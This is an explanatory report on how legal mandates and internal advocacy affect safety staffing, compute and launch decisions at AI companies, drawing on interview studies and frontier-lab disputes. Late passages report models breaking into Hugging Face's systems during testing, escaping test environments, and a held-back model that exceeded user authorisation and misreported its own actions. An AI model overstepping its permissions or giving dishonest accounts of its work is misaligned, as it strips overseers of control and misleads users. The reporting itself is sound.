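# How regulatory compliance changes incentives inside AI companies, and what is known about internal safety advocacy

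## Who decides how much safety work an AI company does?

Safety work at an AI company is the testing, research, security and review meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Staff check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, train it to refuse such requests, protect its files from theft and monitor how people use it after release. In studies of ordinary technology firms, the term also includes work on fairness, privacy and ethics. For each product, someone inside the company decides how many people to assign to this work, how much computing power to give them and how long to delay the launch for it.

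Safety decisions matter most at frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many technology companies have a responsible AI team, which works to find and reduce harms from AI products but often has no authority over those products. An internal advocate is an employee who presses the company for more safety work, whether or not that is part of their job.

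### What safety work uses up

The first resource that safety work requires is staff. People who can probe a frontier model for dangerous abilities can often help build the next one, so product and research teams want them too. Companies differ a good deal in how many people they assign to safety. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which an outside panel graded nine AI companies, OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects, while the Chinese developer Z.ai listed a single safety centre with ten or more technical staff.

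Computing power is harder to share out, because training, research and testing all run on the same kind of chips. Epoch AI, a research group, compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax and found that a model's final training run took only a small share of what each company spent on computing for research and development. Companies at the frontier spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work, so a safety test competes for chips mostly with other people's experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now run more experiments with the help of AI coding agents. People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

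Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, and that the company will not bill customers for it. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was about to release, while staff tested its research systems by attacking them and strengthened their defenses. OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its models had broken into the systems of the code-hosting firm Hugging Face during a test, and there was early evidence that a coming model might reach the top tier of the company's scale for hacking ability.

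Of the resources safety work uses, calendar time causes the most friction before a launch. A company can't finish testing a model until the model is nearly finished, so tests crowd into the last weeks, when the company may already have promised customers a release date.

### Who holds the decisions

A decision right is the recognised power to approve, fund, delay or stop something inside a company. For example, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has delegated to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe enough to ship.

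In most companies, several people each control part of the decision. Executives set budgets and headcount. Product leads manage the launch date and features, and research leads divide computing power among projects. Legal staff advise on what the law allows, and a launch that looks unlawful will usually wait for their review. The board of directors supervises the chief executive and seldom considers individual launches.

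Senior leaders tend to have the final say on a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compiles the published safety policies of twelve developers as of December 2025. Several companies have since revised theirs. Five of the twelve described the final decision as follows.

| Company | Who takes the final decision |
|---|---|
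| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Amazon | Senior leadership |
| Meta | A leadership team, which can also ask for more testing |
| Cohere | The chief scientist, by delegation from the chief executive |
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee, on risks that a working group brings to it |

In the table, only Naver, a South Korean company, leaves the decision to its board. NVIDIA's policy instead describes separate risk teams with authority to intervene in launch decisions.

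Such descriptions can lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they name an owner for every key risk, whether a risk committee of managers meets regularly, and whether there is a protocol for go/no-go decisions. One company scored zero on the first two. It got half marks on the third because its framework gave criteria for deployment but left unclear who applies them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that outsiders know far less about models that a company uses only internally.

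### One request for two more weeks

Suppose an engineer is testing a model that the company plans to release at the end of the month. The model scored just below the warning level on automated tests. The engineer doubts the result, because a more skilful user with better tools might get more out of the model, and asks for two more weeks, some outside biologists and a share of the computing cluster.

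The engineer's manager can offer only the team's hours and its unused computing power. Anything more has to come from a research lead, who would be taking it from someone else's experiments. Research leads build their reputations by producing better models, which are also what their superiors look at. Lending out computing power slows that work, and if the extra testing finds nothing, they have little to show for it.

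The product lead decides whether to allow a two-week delay, and the company usually measures that lead's success by the launch and the usage figures that follow. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), practitioners report that product managers often see this sort of work as stalling launches or endangering revenue. A lead doesn't have to refuse outright, because saying "Let's do it after the launch" has much the same effect.

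If both leads put the engineer off, there may be a formal route past them. OpenAI has published its own in enough detail to follow, in an appendix to the second version (April 2025) of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. These rules may not last, because OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

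Under these rules the test results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or it can recommend a "deep dive". The engineer wants a deep dive, which is slow work by human experts, outside evaluators or even a biology laboratory. But since the automated scores stayed below the warning level, the group may also recommend nothing further. If the model needs safeguards, the group has a second chance to ask for more evaluation when it reviews them. Its members are to keep whatever they recommend "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which weighs against a two-week delay based on a hunch.

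The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, accepts any remaining risk and is responsible for resourcing the work. Leadership may also decide without the group. The appendix states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning hold up a decision by withholding its advice.

The chief executive is thus the first person the request reaches who can grant all of it: the people, the computing power and the two weeks. The chief executive also answers to investors and watches rivals' release dates. A dangerous product would hurt the company too, but the harm from a skipped test may never come, while waiting for the test means a missed launch date that everyone sees.

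The board sits above the chief executive and can reverse the chief executive's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can call for reports and review decisions. Directors are responsible for the whole company and rely on others for information, so they would hear about a dispute over two weeks of testing only if somebody told them. The engineer has some ways to raise it, since employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report a suspected breach of the framework. But a chief executive who hears the advice and refuses the extra two weeks has not obviously breached anything.

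Legal staff are responsible for keeping the company out of legal trouble, so if no law applies to the test, they have little reason to delay the launch for it. If a law did apply, the engineer would have an ally whose performance isn't judged by whether the product ships.

### A team, a budget and the power to delay

Companies often answer questions about safety by pointing to their safety teams. Having such a team means the company employs people to do safety work, but management can reorganise the team at will. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this.

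The engineer in the example belongs to a team but still cannot run the test without a budget for computing power and outside experts. Many real teams seem to be in a similar position. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that the work had become more professional but organisational support was still uneven.

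A budget also doesn't make a company wait for test results. Even with the cluster and the biologists, the engineer could start the test on Monday and see the model go on sale on Wednesday, before the result was in. Only the power to delay a launch can make it depend on the result, and that is the power companies are least willing to give away. The panel behind the safety index recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

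Companies sometimes delay a release even when their researchers have no power to require it. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers voiced concerns. Under the published rules, though, researchers can only ask for a delay, which leadership can grant or refuse, and granting one request doesn't oblige leadership to grant the next.

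### Promises and legal duties

Most of these arrangements began as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no regulator can enforce as such. For instance, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish protocols for handling severe risks. A company can rewrite such a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models neared a danger line.

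A compliance mandate is a legal duty to do, document or disclose something, backed by a penalty. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework may look much like the Seoul protocols, but a developer can now break the law by departing from it.

Mandates lead companies to set up a compliance function, the staff and officers who make sure the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI's legal department does part of this work by overseeing updates to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A chief compliance officer is among those who may propose changes.

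A company can have all this and still test no more than before. Decoupling is a gap between a company's stated policy and what its teams do. For example, the policy may call for a review before every launch, but the product team holds the review afterwards. Ali and colleagues found such a gap between the AI principles that companies publish and their daily practice.

The matter remains open under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. The California law requires the company to keep that commitment. The framework also makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks under the European rules. For more detail on who governs deployment, however, it refers to the same appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive decides and the Safety Advisory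 Group advises. The engineer would therefore have a stronger argument for the two weeks than before, but would still have to persuade the chief executive.

Two questions about this situation need to be tested against evidence. The first is whether a compliance mandate moves budget and authority towards safety work, so that the engineer's request reaches people with both a reason to grant it and the power to do so. The second is whether persistent, well-placed internal advocates can obtain the same staff, computing power and delays without a mandate. Some people believe they can, while others believe they mostly cannot.

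## What happens when engineers ask for safety resources?

Most of what researchers know about requests for safety resources comes from asking the people who make them. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In 106 of them, researchers interviewed practitioners, an average of 27 per study. Many of the rest relied on surveys or workshops. Researchers observed people at work in only three studies and ran controlled experiments in only two.

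Interviews can show how a manager turned down an engineer's request for time for safety work and how the engineer interpreted the refusal. They are a poor guide to how often managers refuse such requests, and they can't show whether the same engineer would have been given the time at a different company.

In more than 120 of the 161 papers, researchers mentioned that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. That count needs some caution because it includes any paper that mentions the problem, and many of the interviewees do this work themselves and would naturally like more support for it. Still, the complaint appears from the earliest papers, in 2019, through those of 2025, and separate groups of researchers heard it from people in quite different jobs. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so the criticism comes partly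 from inside the industry.

### Staff, time and money

Practitioners in many of the studies described their responsible AI teams as severely understaffed. Companies often have engineers and data scientists who could test a model for bias, but tend to assign them to building it instead. Deng and colleagues found that even managers who lead responsible AI work often give new positions to product and model development. Designers, user researchers and policy specialists are also in short supply, and those who are hired have little job security. Team members end up doing tasks outside their formal roles, which many of the studies cite as a major cause of burnout.

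Safety staff also rarely set their own schedule. They work within the timelines and budgets of the model developers or product teams, who have planned for a launch. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners described needs similar to those of the engineer in the earlier example, who asked for two more weeks and some outside biologists. Some said deadlines had limited them to surface checks for bias when they could have done deeper ones. Others wanted outside specialists to help evaluate a model but gave up because the budget was too small or the specialists weren't available in time.

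Leaders push back most when a request would cost money or delay a launch, and their refusals affect who keeps asking. Practitioners in several studies said colleagues had moved to other work because it had more resources. Some who stayed said they could no longer do the job to their own standard and worried that it was turning into box-ticking. A company that keeps refusing may therefore get fewer requests over time, and its managers could easily wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away.

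Safety work is harder at start-ups than at large companies. People at small firms recognised that they ought to check their models for bias or be able to explain the models' outputs, but the firm's survival came first. An engineer at a large company can at least take a concern to a dedicated team.

### What has improved since 2023

In studies from before 2023, safety work usually happened because one person cared about it or the press had reported a failure. Developers told researchers that they had found bias by chance, or had started a fairness check after a chat at the water cooler. Many had never tested for fairness.

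Later studies describe more organised efforts. Companies have created jobs such as AI ethics specialist and responsible AI engineer. Many practitioners now follow an in-house procedure for fairness testing, and some teams look for bias while they are still deciding what to build. Some leading firms require AI tools to meet set risk thresholds before deployment.

Most of this comparison rests on interviews with different people in different years, and companies with progress to show may be more willing to let their staff talk. Vaast, whose study is among the 161, avoided comparing different people by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue.

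Documentation is the clearest example of a changed incentive. Recording how a model was built and how it behaves used to be unrewarded work that conscientious employees did in their own time. Some companies now include it in certain employees' performance indicators, and those employees keep doing it even though it is laborious.

Resources and authority have grown less. Practitioners in the most recent papers still reported far fewer staff for responsible AI than for core development. Some companies have set up AI review boards, but Deng and colleagues found that these remain fairly rare and often lack clear authority, a budget or a fixed place in the development process. Companies have mostly supplied the team that the engineer in the example needed, and less often the budget or the power to delay.

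### Volunteers in 2019

The older studies help explain why even having a team counts as progress. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them did some responsible AI work that directly affected products, and the study excluded anyone whose job was purely research. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs. Fourteen of the 26 did it alone.

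Volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews because the review forms had no place for it. Companies judged most interviewees on whether their work brought in revenue. Those on product teams had to translate their work into clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, none of which measures prevented harm.

In several organisations, management set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated a model nearing release and found possible bias in it. The employees had in effect run the pilot project with their own resources, sometimes at risk to their careers. Otherwise, most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press and sometimes from the law.

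Being heard depended a good deal on rank. Several senior interviewees believed that managers listened to their concerns because of their seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team, by contrast, said that more senior people made the decisions and that concerns got stuck somewhere between the managers and the team.

Rakova and colleagues then took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how to reform a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto a system, and wanted no other consideration to override a veto. The participants were enthusiasts who had chosen to attend, so their views are weak evidence of what most engineers want. But the participants knew this work well, and these groups had concluded that better tools and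 training would not be enough without the power to stop a product.

By the time the researchers submitted their paper in October 2020, some of the interviewees had left their organisations.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues looked more closely at how requests fail. They contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because company lawyers had advised against it. Most of the 25 worked or had worked on responsible AI at firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

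Few of these internal advocates met open hostility. Product teams said the work mattered and that they were happy to help, but then ran out of time before the launch. Senior leaders had set the launch date, often to beat investors' expectations. A former engineer said vice-presidents had no reason to support a team that was getting in the way of someone else's launch.

If a product relied on a flawed dataset, someone also had to pay for a new one or pay people to relabel the old one. Companies had often set no money aside for this, so advocates tried to persuade the product team to fund it from the project's budget.

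Timing added to the difficulty because product teams often consulted the responsible AI team after training the model, when a serious change could mean redoing months of work just before a deadline. Advocates who joined at the design stage had a much easier time because their suggestions could still shape the product without delaying it. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of every project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval, and they mostly liked this arrangement.

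Performance metrics set a standard of proof that advocates could rarely meet. A doctoral student who had interned at a large platform said his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. This required predicting the future with hard numbers, which he never saw anyone there do. Without that proof, the company carried on as before. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and nobody could tell them. Some interviewees hoped that legal standards would eventually specify one.

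Reorganisations also made safety advocacy harder, though less visibly. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Advocates without formal authority rely on knowing whom to ask, and each reorganisation makes much of that knowledge useless.

As a result, individual employees bear a risk that the company has not taken on. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to blow the whistle, and he saw no protection for anyone who did. Interviewees also said that the people most committed to the work often belong to groups that face discrimination, and that they face worse consequences for speaking up.

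Ali and colleagues also heard from a director at a large company who said he had never needed the fairness team, since the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers then wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies from acquaintances are weak evidence, but they suggest that some failures may happen simply because product managers don't know there is a team to consult.

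### What engineers do after a refusal

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied software engineers in general, not just advocates with an official role. They asked an open question about whether the engineers had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Most interviewees were contractors, worked for firms that sell to other businesses, or wrote software at companies outside the technology industry. Only one worked at a very large technology firm.

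What happened next depended heavily on how much of the business a concern called into question. Some of the cases ended as follows.

| The concern | What the engineer did | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|
| Possible safety fault in a simulation of construction cranes | Reported it | Launched a large investigation and traced it to a data entry error |
| An app that tracked employees' location all day | Proposed tracking them only on the work site | The manager agreed about privacy but refused the fix as too much work |
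| Rounded map coordinates that could wrongly deny people insurance | Proposed flagging borderline cases for a further check | The client dismissed the idea, and the manager threatened to fire the engineer |
| A project to identify people by their faces | Argued that the team had too few staff and proposed an easier task with fewer risks | Changed the project |
| A rushed update to hospital software | Refused to do the work | Reconsidered whether the update was necessary |

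The same engineer raised both the crane problem and the insurance problem, and the technical fix was modest both times. The cases differed in whether the people with the money already had a reason to worry. The crane industry had just had several widely reported accidents, and everyone was anxious to get the simulations right. In the insurance case, the client saw no problem, although the engineer had lost belongings in a flood and knew what a missing policy could mean.

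Some engineers whose efforts failed worked slowly on purpose or asked for another project. Others resigned, usually as a last resort. Resigning eased their consciences but seldom gave them much control over the outcome, because the company could hire someone else. In a few cases a client cancelled a project after a key developer left, or the developer thought the project could not continue without them.

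Engineers' personal circumstances also mattered. Those with savings, or with nobody to support, found it easier to refuse. Those on an American H-1B visa, which ties the right to stay in the country to a job, might have only a short time to find another employer if they left. One interviewee was so distressed by an assignment that he threw up in the car park before work. A few people said that a friendly boss made it harder to object.

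The engineers in this study volunteered because they had a story to tell, so Widder and colleagues make no claim about how common such concerns are. In a larger survey from 2024, researchers in Oslo found that more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). We don't know from this finding how many of them had asked for anything to change.

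### What product managers think they can approve

Engineers and responsible AI staff tend to see the product manager as the person to convince. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers whether they agreed. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Google funded the work.

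Many of the managers thought the real decision lay with senior leaders, and saw their own job as keeping to the standards those leaders had set. Some, especially at larger companies, assumed another team had already checked the product. One said he trusted that colleagues had approved a tool before it reached him. Another said promotions were closely tied to shipping products. So an engineer may believe the product manager decides, while the product manager believes someone higher up does, and a concern can go unaddressed because no one takes responsibility for it.

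In the survey, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsible use of generative AI looked like, and 46% said they lacked resources or tools. Easy precautions were the most common. About 47% had taken steps to protect private data, which one person can do without asking anybody. Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Audits and adversarial testing take a team, time and usually a senior manager's approval.

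Smith and colleagues then checked which working conditions went together with which precautions. People who reported that their leaders were committed to responsible AI had odds of a precaution between 1.94 and 4.42 times those of people who didn't, depending on the precaution and after adjusting for company size and industry. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

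An odds ratio of 4.42 means that the odds are 4.42 times as high, not that people are 4.42 times as likely to do something, although the paper's wording sometimes suggests the latter. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people without committed leaders audit their tools. Their odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.42 gives odds of 0.49 for people with committed leaders, or about 33 in 100, which is a little over three times as many. If 40 out of 100 had audited their tools to begin with, the same ratio would raise the figure to about 75, which is less than twice as many.

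The most striking result has the same problem. According to the abstract, some practices became up to fourteen times more likely. That figure is an odds ratio of 14.44 between having a company policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. Only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial testing, so a few different answers could have changed the ratio substantially.

The survey also cannot show that committed leaders cause more testing. The same person described both the leaders and the precautions at the same time, and someone who cares about safety may notice both more readily. A bank's customers or lawyers might push its leaders to talk about safety and its teams to test, without either causing the other. Employees at a company that already tests its products might also conclude from the testing that its leaders must be committed. To separate these explanations, researchers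 would need to follow companies over time, ideally through a change of leadership or policy unrelated to how careful the teams already were.

The sample is also loosely defined. Only 49% of the survey respondents called themselves product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Many were in manufacturing, retail or finance, and using a chatbot at work was enough to qualify. The interviews do support the idea that leadership matters, since several managers said they could slow down for safety only if their superiors had made it a priority. That is believable and fits what advocates told other researchers, but it relies on managers' own accounts of their choices.

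### The companies that researchers have not reached

Everyone in these studies agreed to talk about a subject that can damage a career. Those who refused may have had worse experiences, stricter employers, or nothing to complain about, and it is hard to know which. The sample is also mostly Western. Only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included anyone from Asia, so we can learn little from them about how a Chinese developer such as Z.ai or MiniMax would respond to a request.

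Most of the research also concerns older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications or rank search results. Practitioners described shortages of people, time and money. Computing power, which a frontier developer has to divide between safety tests and research, hardly comes up.

The largest gap in the evidence is at the frontier developers. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study how this work gets done at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and they suspect that the speed and high stakes there create distinct problems. Requests for safety resources could succeed more often at these companies than elsewhere, because some of their staff and founders came to AI out of concern about its dangers. They could also succeed less often, because a company can lose its lead over a rival through a few weeks' delay. We can't tell from interviews at ordinary technology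 firms which is closer to the truth.

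## What have safety staff at frontier AI companies won and lost?

Few researchers have interviewed safety staff at the frontier developers, but some staff have made their disputes public by resigning in open letters, talking to reporters or signing petitions, and their employers have answered. In most of these cases, we know one side's account much better than the other's. We can still ask whether pressure from staff, public attention, an executive's own view or a legal duty decided each outcome.

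### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, led it. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by that July, and OpenAI was buying chips quickly. If a company with 100 chips promises 20 of them and then grows to 1,000 chips, those 20 make up 2% of the total. The promise also had no schedule, so OpenAI could have spread the computing power evenly over the four years or provided most of it in the last one.

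In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing anonymous sources, that the team had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote under his own name that his team had been struggling for computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His account supports the anonymous sources on the shortage but doesn't establish its size, which outsiders would need usage figures from OpenAI to calculate.

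OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then wrote that they would accept later release dates if a model had not met their safety bar. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

No law required OpenAI to keep the promise, so its leaders could decide requests case by case. Their reasons are harder to establish. Sutskever had voted with other directors to remove Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Sutskever lost his board seat. That probably left the Superalignment team without its best-placed advocate, regardless of what anyone thought of its research.

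To explain the wider run of departures, Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. If that fairly summarizes his views, the team was asking for a fifth of a scarce resource from someone who was not very convinced by its approach.

An earlier dispute at OpenAI had also ended in departures. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, according to *OpenAI #16*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. One was that OpenAI keep its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any other careful project that came close to building human-level AI first. Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, where he can approve such requests himself as chief executive.

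### The exit agreements

Safety staff won a clearer victory over OpenAI's terms for departing employees. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that employees who left had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many employees were worth far more than their salary.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the month before, refused to sign. He said the shares at stake made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company on a personal blog, quotes him saying he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership".

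OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and never would. Altman said the clause should never have been in the documents, he had not known about it and he was embarrassed. Vox then published company papers with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the promise not to criticise it.

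Public attention is the best explanation for this result. OpenAI had used the agreements for years and dropped them days after the press described them. The threat of legal trouble may have helped, since agreements of this kind can conflict with whistleblower law, but nobody had announced a legal case at that point. OpenAI also had little to lose by dropping them, since doing so took no chips from another team and delayed no product, and keeping them would have put off the researchers it wanted to hire.

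The agreements also distort what we know about the years before 2024. A safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2022 after the company refused a request had a strong financial reason to keep quiet about the refusal.

### Closed teams and the departures of February 2026

OpenAI kept creating and closing safety teams. In October 2024, it disbanded its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) According to *OpenAI 2024-2025*, Brundage wrote that his research would be "more impactful externally".

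OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, lasted about sixteen months, until February 2026. OpenAI transferred the team's seven members, according to *AI Culture*, an anonymous compilation, and gave Achiam the new title of chief futurist. *OpenAI 2024-2025* describes the job as having no defined responsibilities. Achiam left the company in July.

When a company closes a safety team, the work can continue, and the members may do as much good inside the product groups. But they lose a leader who can request staff and computing power for safety alone, and instead have to ask a manager who has other things to deliver.

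That February, researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team of safeguards researchers, left Anthropic and wrote in an open letter that he had seen how hard it was, in himself and in the company, to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and explained her objections in the New York Times.

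The two departures are weak evidence about what happens to requests for safety work. Sharma's letter described a general pressure to set aside what matters but did not name a request that Anthropic had refused. Hitzig objected to a business model. Her case resembles the older studies in one respect, since her company had already made the revenue decision and she could only leave.

### The Anthropic researchers who agreed in public

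Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had more effect, partly because of what his colleagues did next. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and was not on a safety team. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Nolan (2026) covered in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

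Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt they had to develop advanced AI first because no rival would be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He also didn't think private companies should decide on their own whether to develop advanced AI.

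Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

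Advocates at ordinary technology firms struggle to convince a vice-president that the harm is real, and much of the usual advice to internal advocates addresses that problem. If Marks is right about senior staff, Anthropic has a different one. Hubinger and Marks describe leaders who already believe the harm is real but think it would do no good for Anthropic to slow down on its own, and an engineer can't change that view with better evidence about one model.

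Both men said this and kept their jobs, at least at first. Few critics at any company have done that. Each leads a team, and Rakova and colleagues found that seniority made it easier to be heard. A junior tester might not want to take the same risk.

The dispute followed a much larger effort in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had since taken steps to pause training "partly in response". That is the most direct claim that staff pressure slowed a frontier developer, but it is a reporter's judgement. Both companies were also investigating models that had broken out of test environments, which would have been reason enough to pause training.

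A few days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The resignation more likely affected the timing of this step than its content, because a company would normally need longer than a few days to plan it.

### David Robinson and the rules he wrote

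David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier launches, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He resigned in early October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic.

He complained that OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he gave the break-in at Hugging Face as an example.

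Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power stations. He meant several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human mistake could not lead to disaster, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*OpenAI安全部门员工辞职，呼吁采取核电级别的防护措施*). OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

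Robinson thought the trouble went deeper than particular rules or new laws. That is awkward for anyone who expects a compliance mandate to solve the problem, because he had written the rules and watched people apply them in launch after launch. But the framework he drafted leaves every final decision to the chief executive, so his experience shows what happens under advisory rules and is less informative about rules that would take the decision away from the person who wants to launch.

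OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing three safety researchers that autumn, saying they had handled sensitive information outside the proper procedures. Achiam, by then an outsider, objected that OpenAI had disclosed too little. He accepted that safety researchers can't be free to reveal any technical secret they like, but thought that judging such a drastic step depended heavily on the kind of information involved. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Whatever the three did, their dismissal gives other employees reason to be careful about what they put in writing.

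### The model OpenAI held back

The best-documented success for safety staff at OpenAI came in September 2026, when the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reported that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

The researchers had test results showing that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within what the user had authorised and at reporting honestly on what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month, so holding it back had a commercial cost. News reports differed on whether OpenAI was delaying the model or had dropped it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite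 Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company would not release it.

This request was easier to grant than the Superalignment team's request for computing power to research systems that did not yet exist. Business customers don't want a coding agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did, so the product side had its own reason to wait. The company could also compare the agent with an older model, so nobody had to predict a future harm in dollars.

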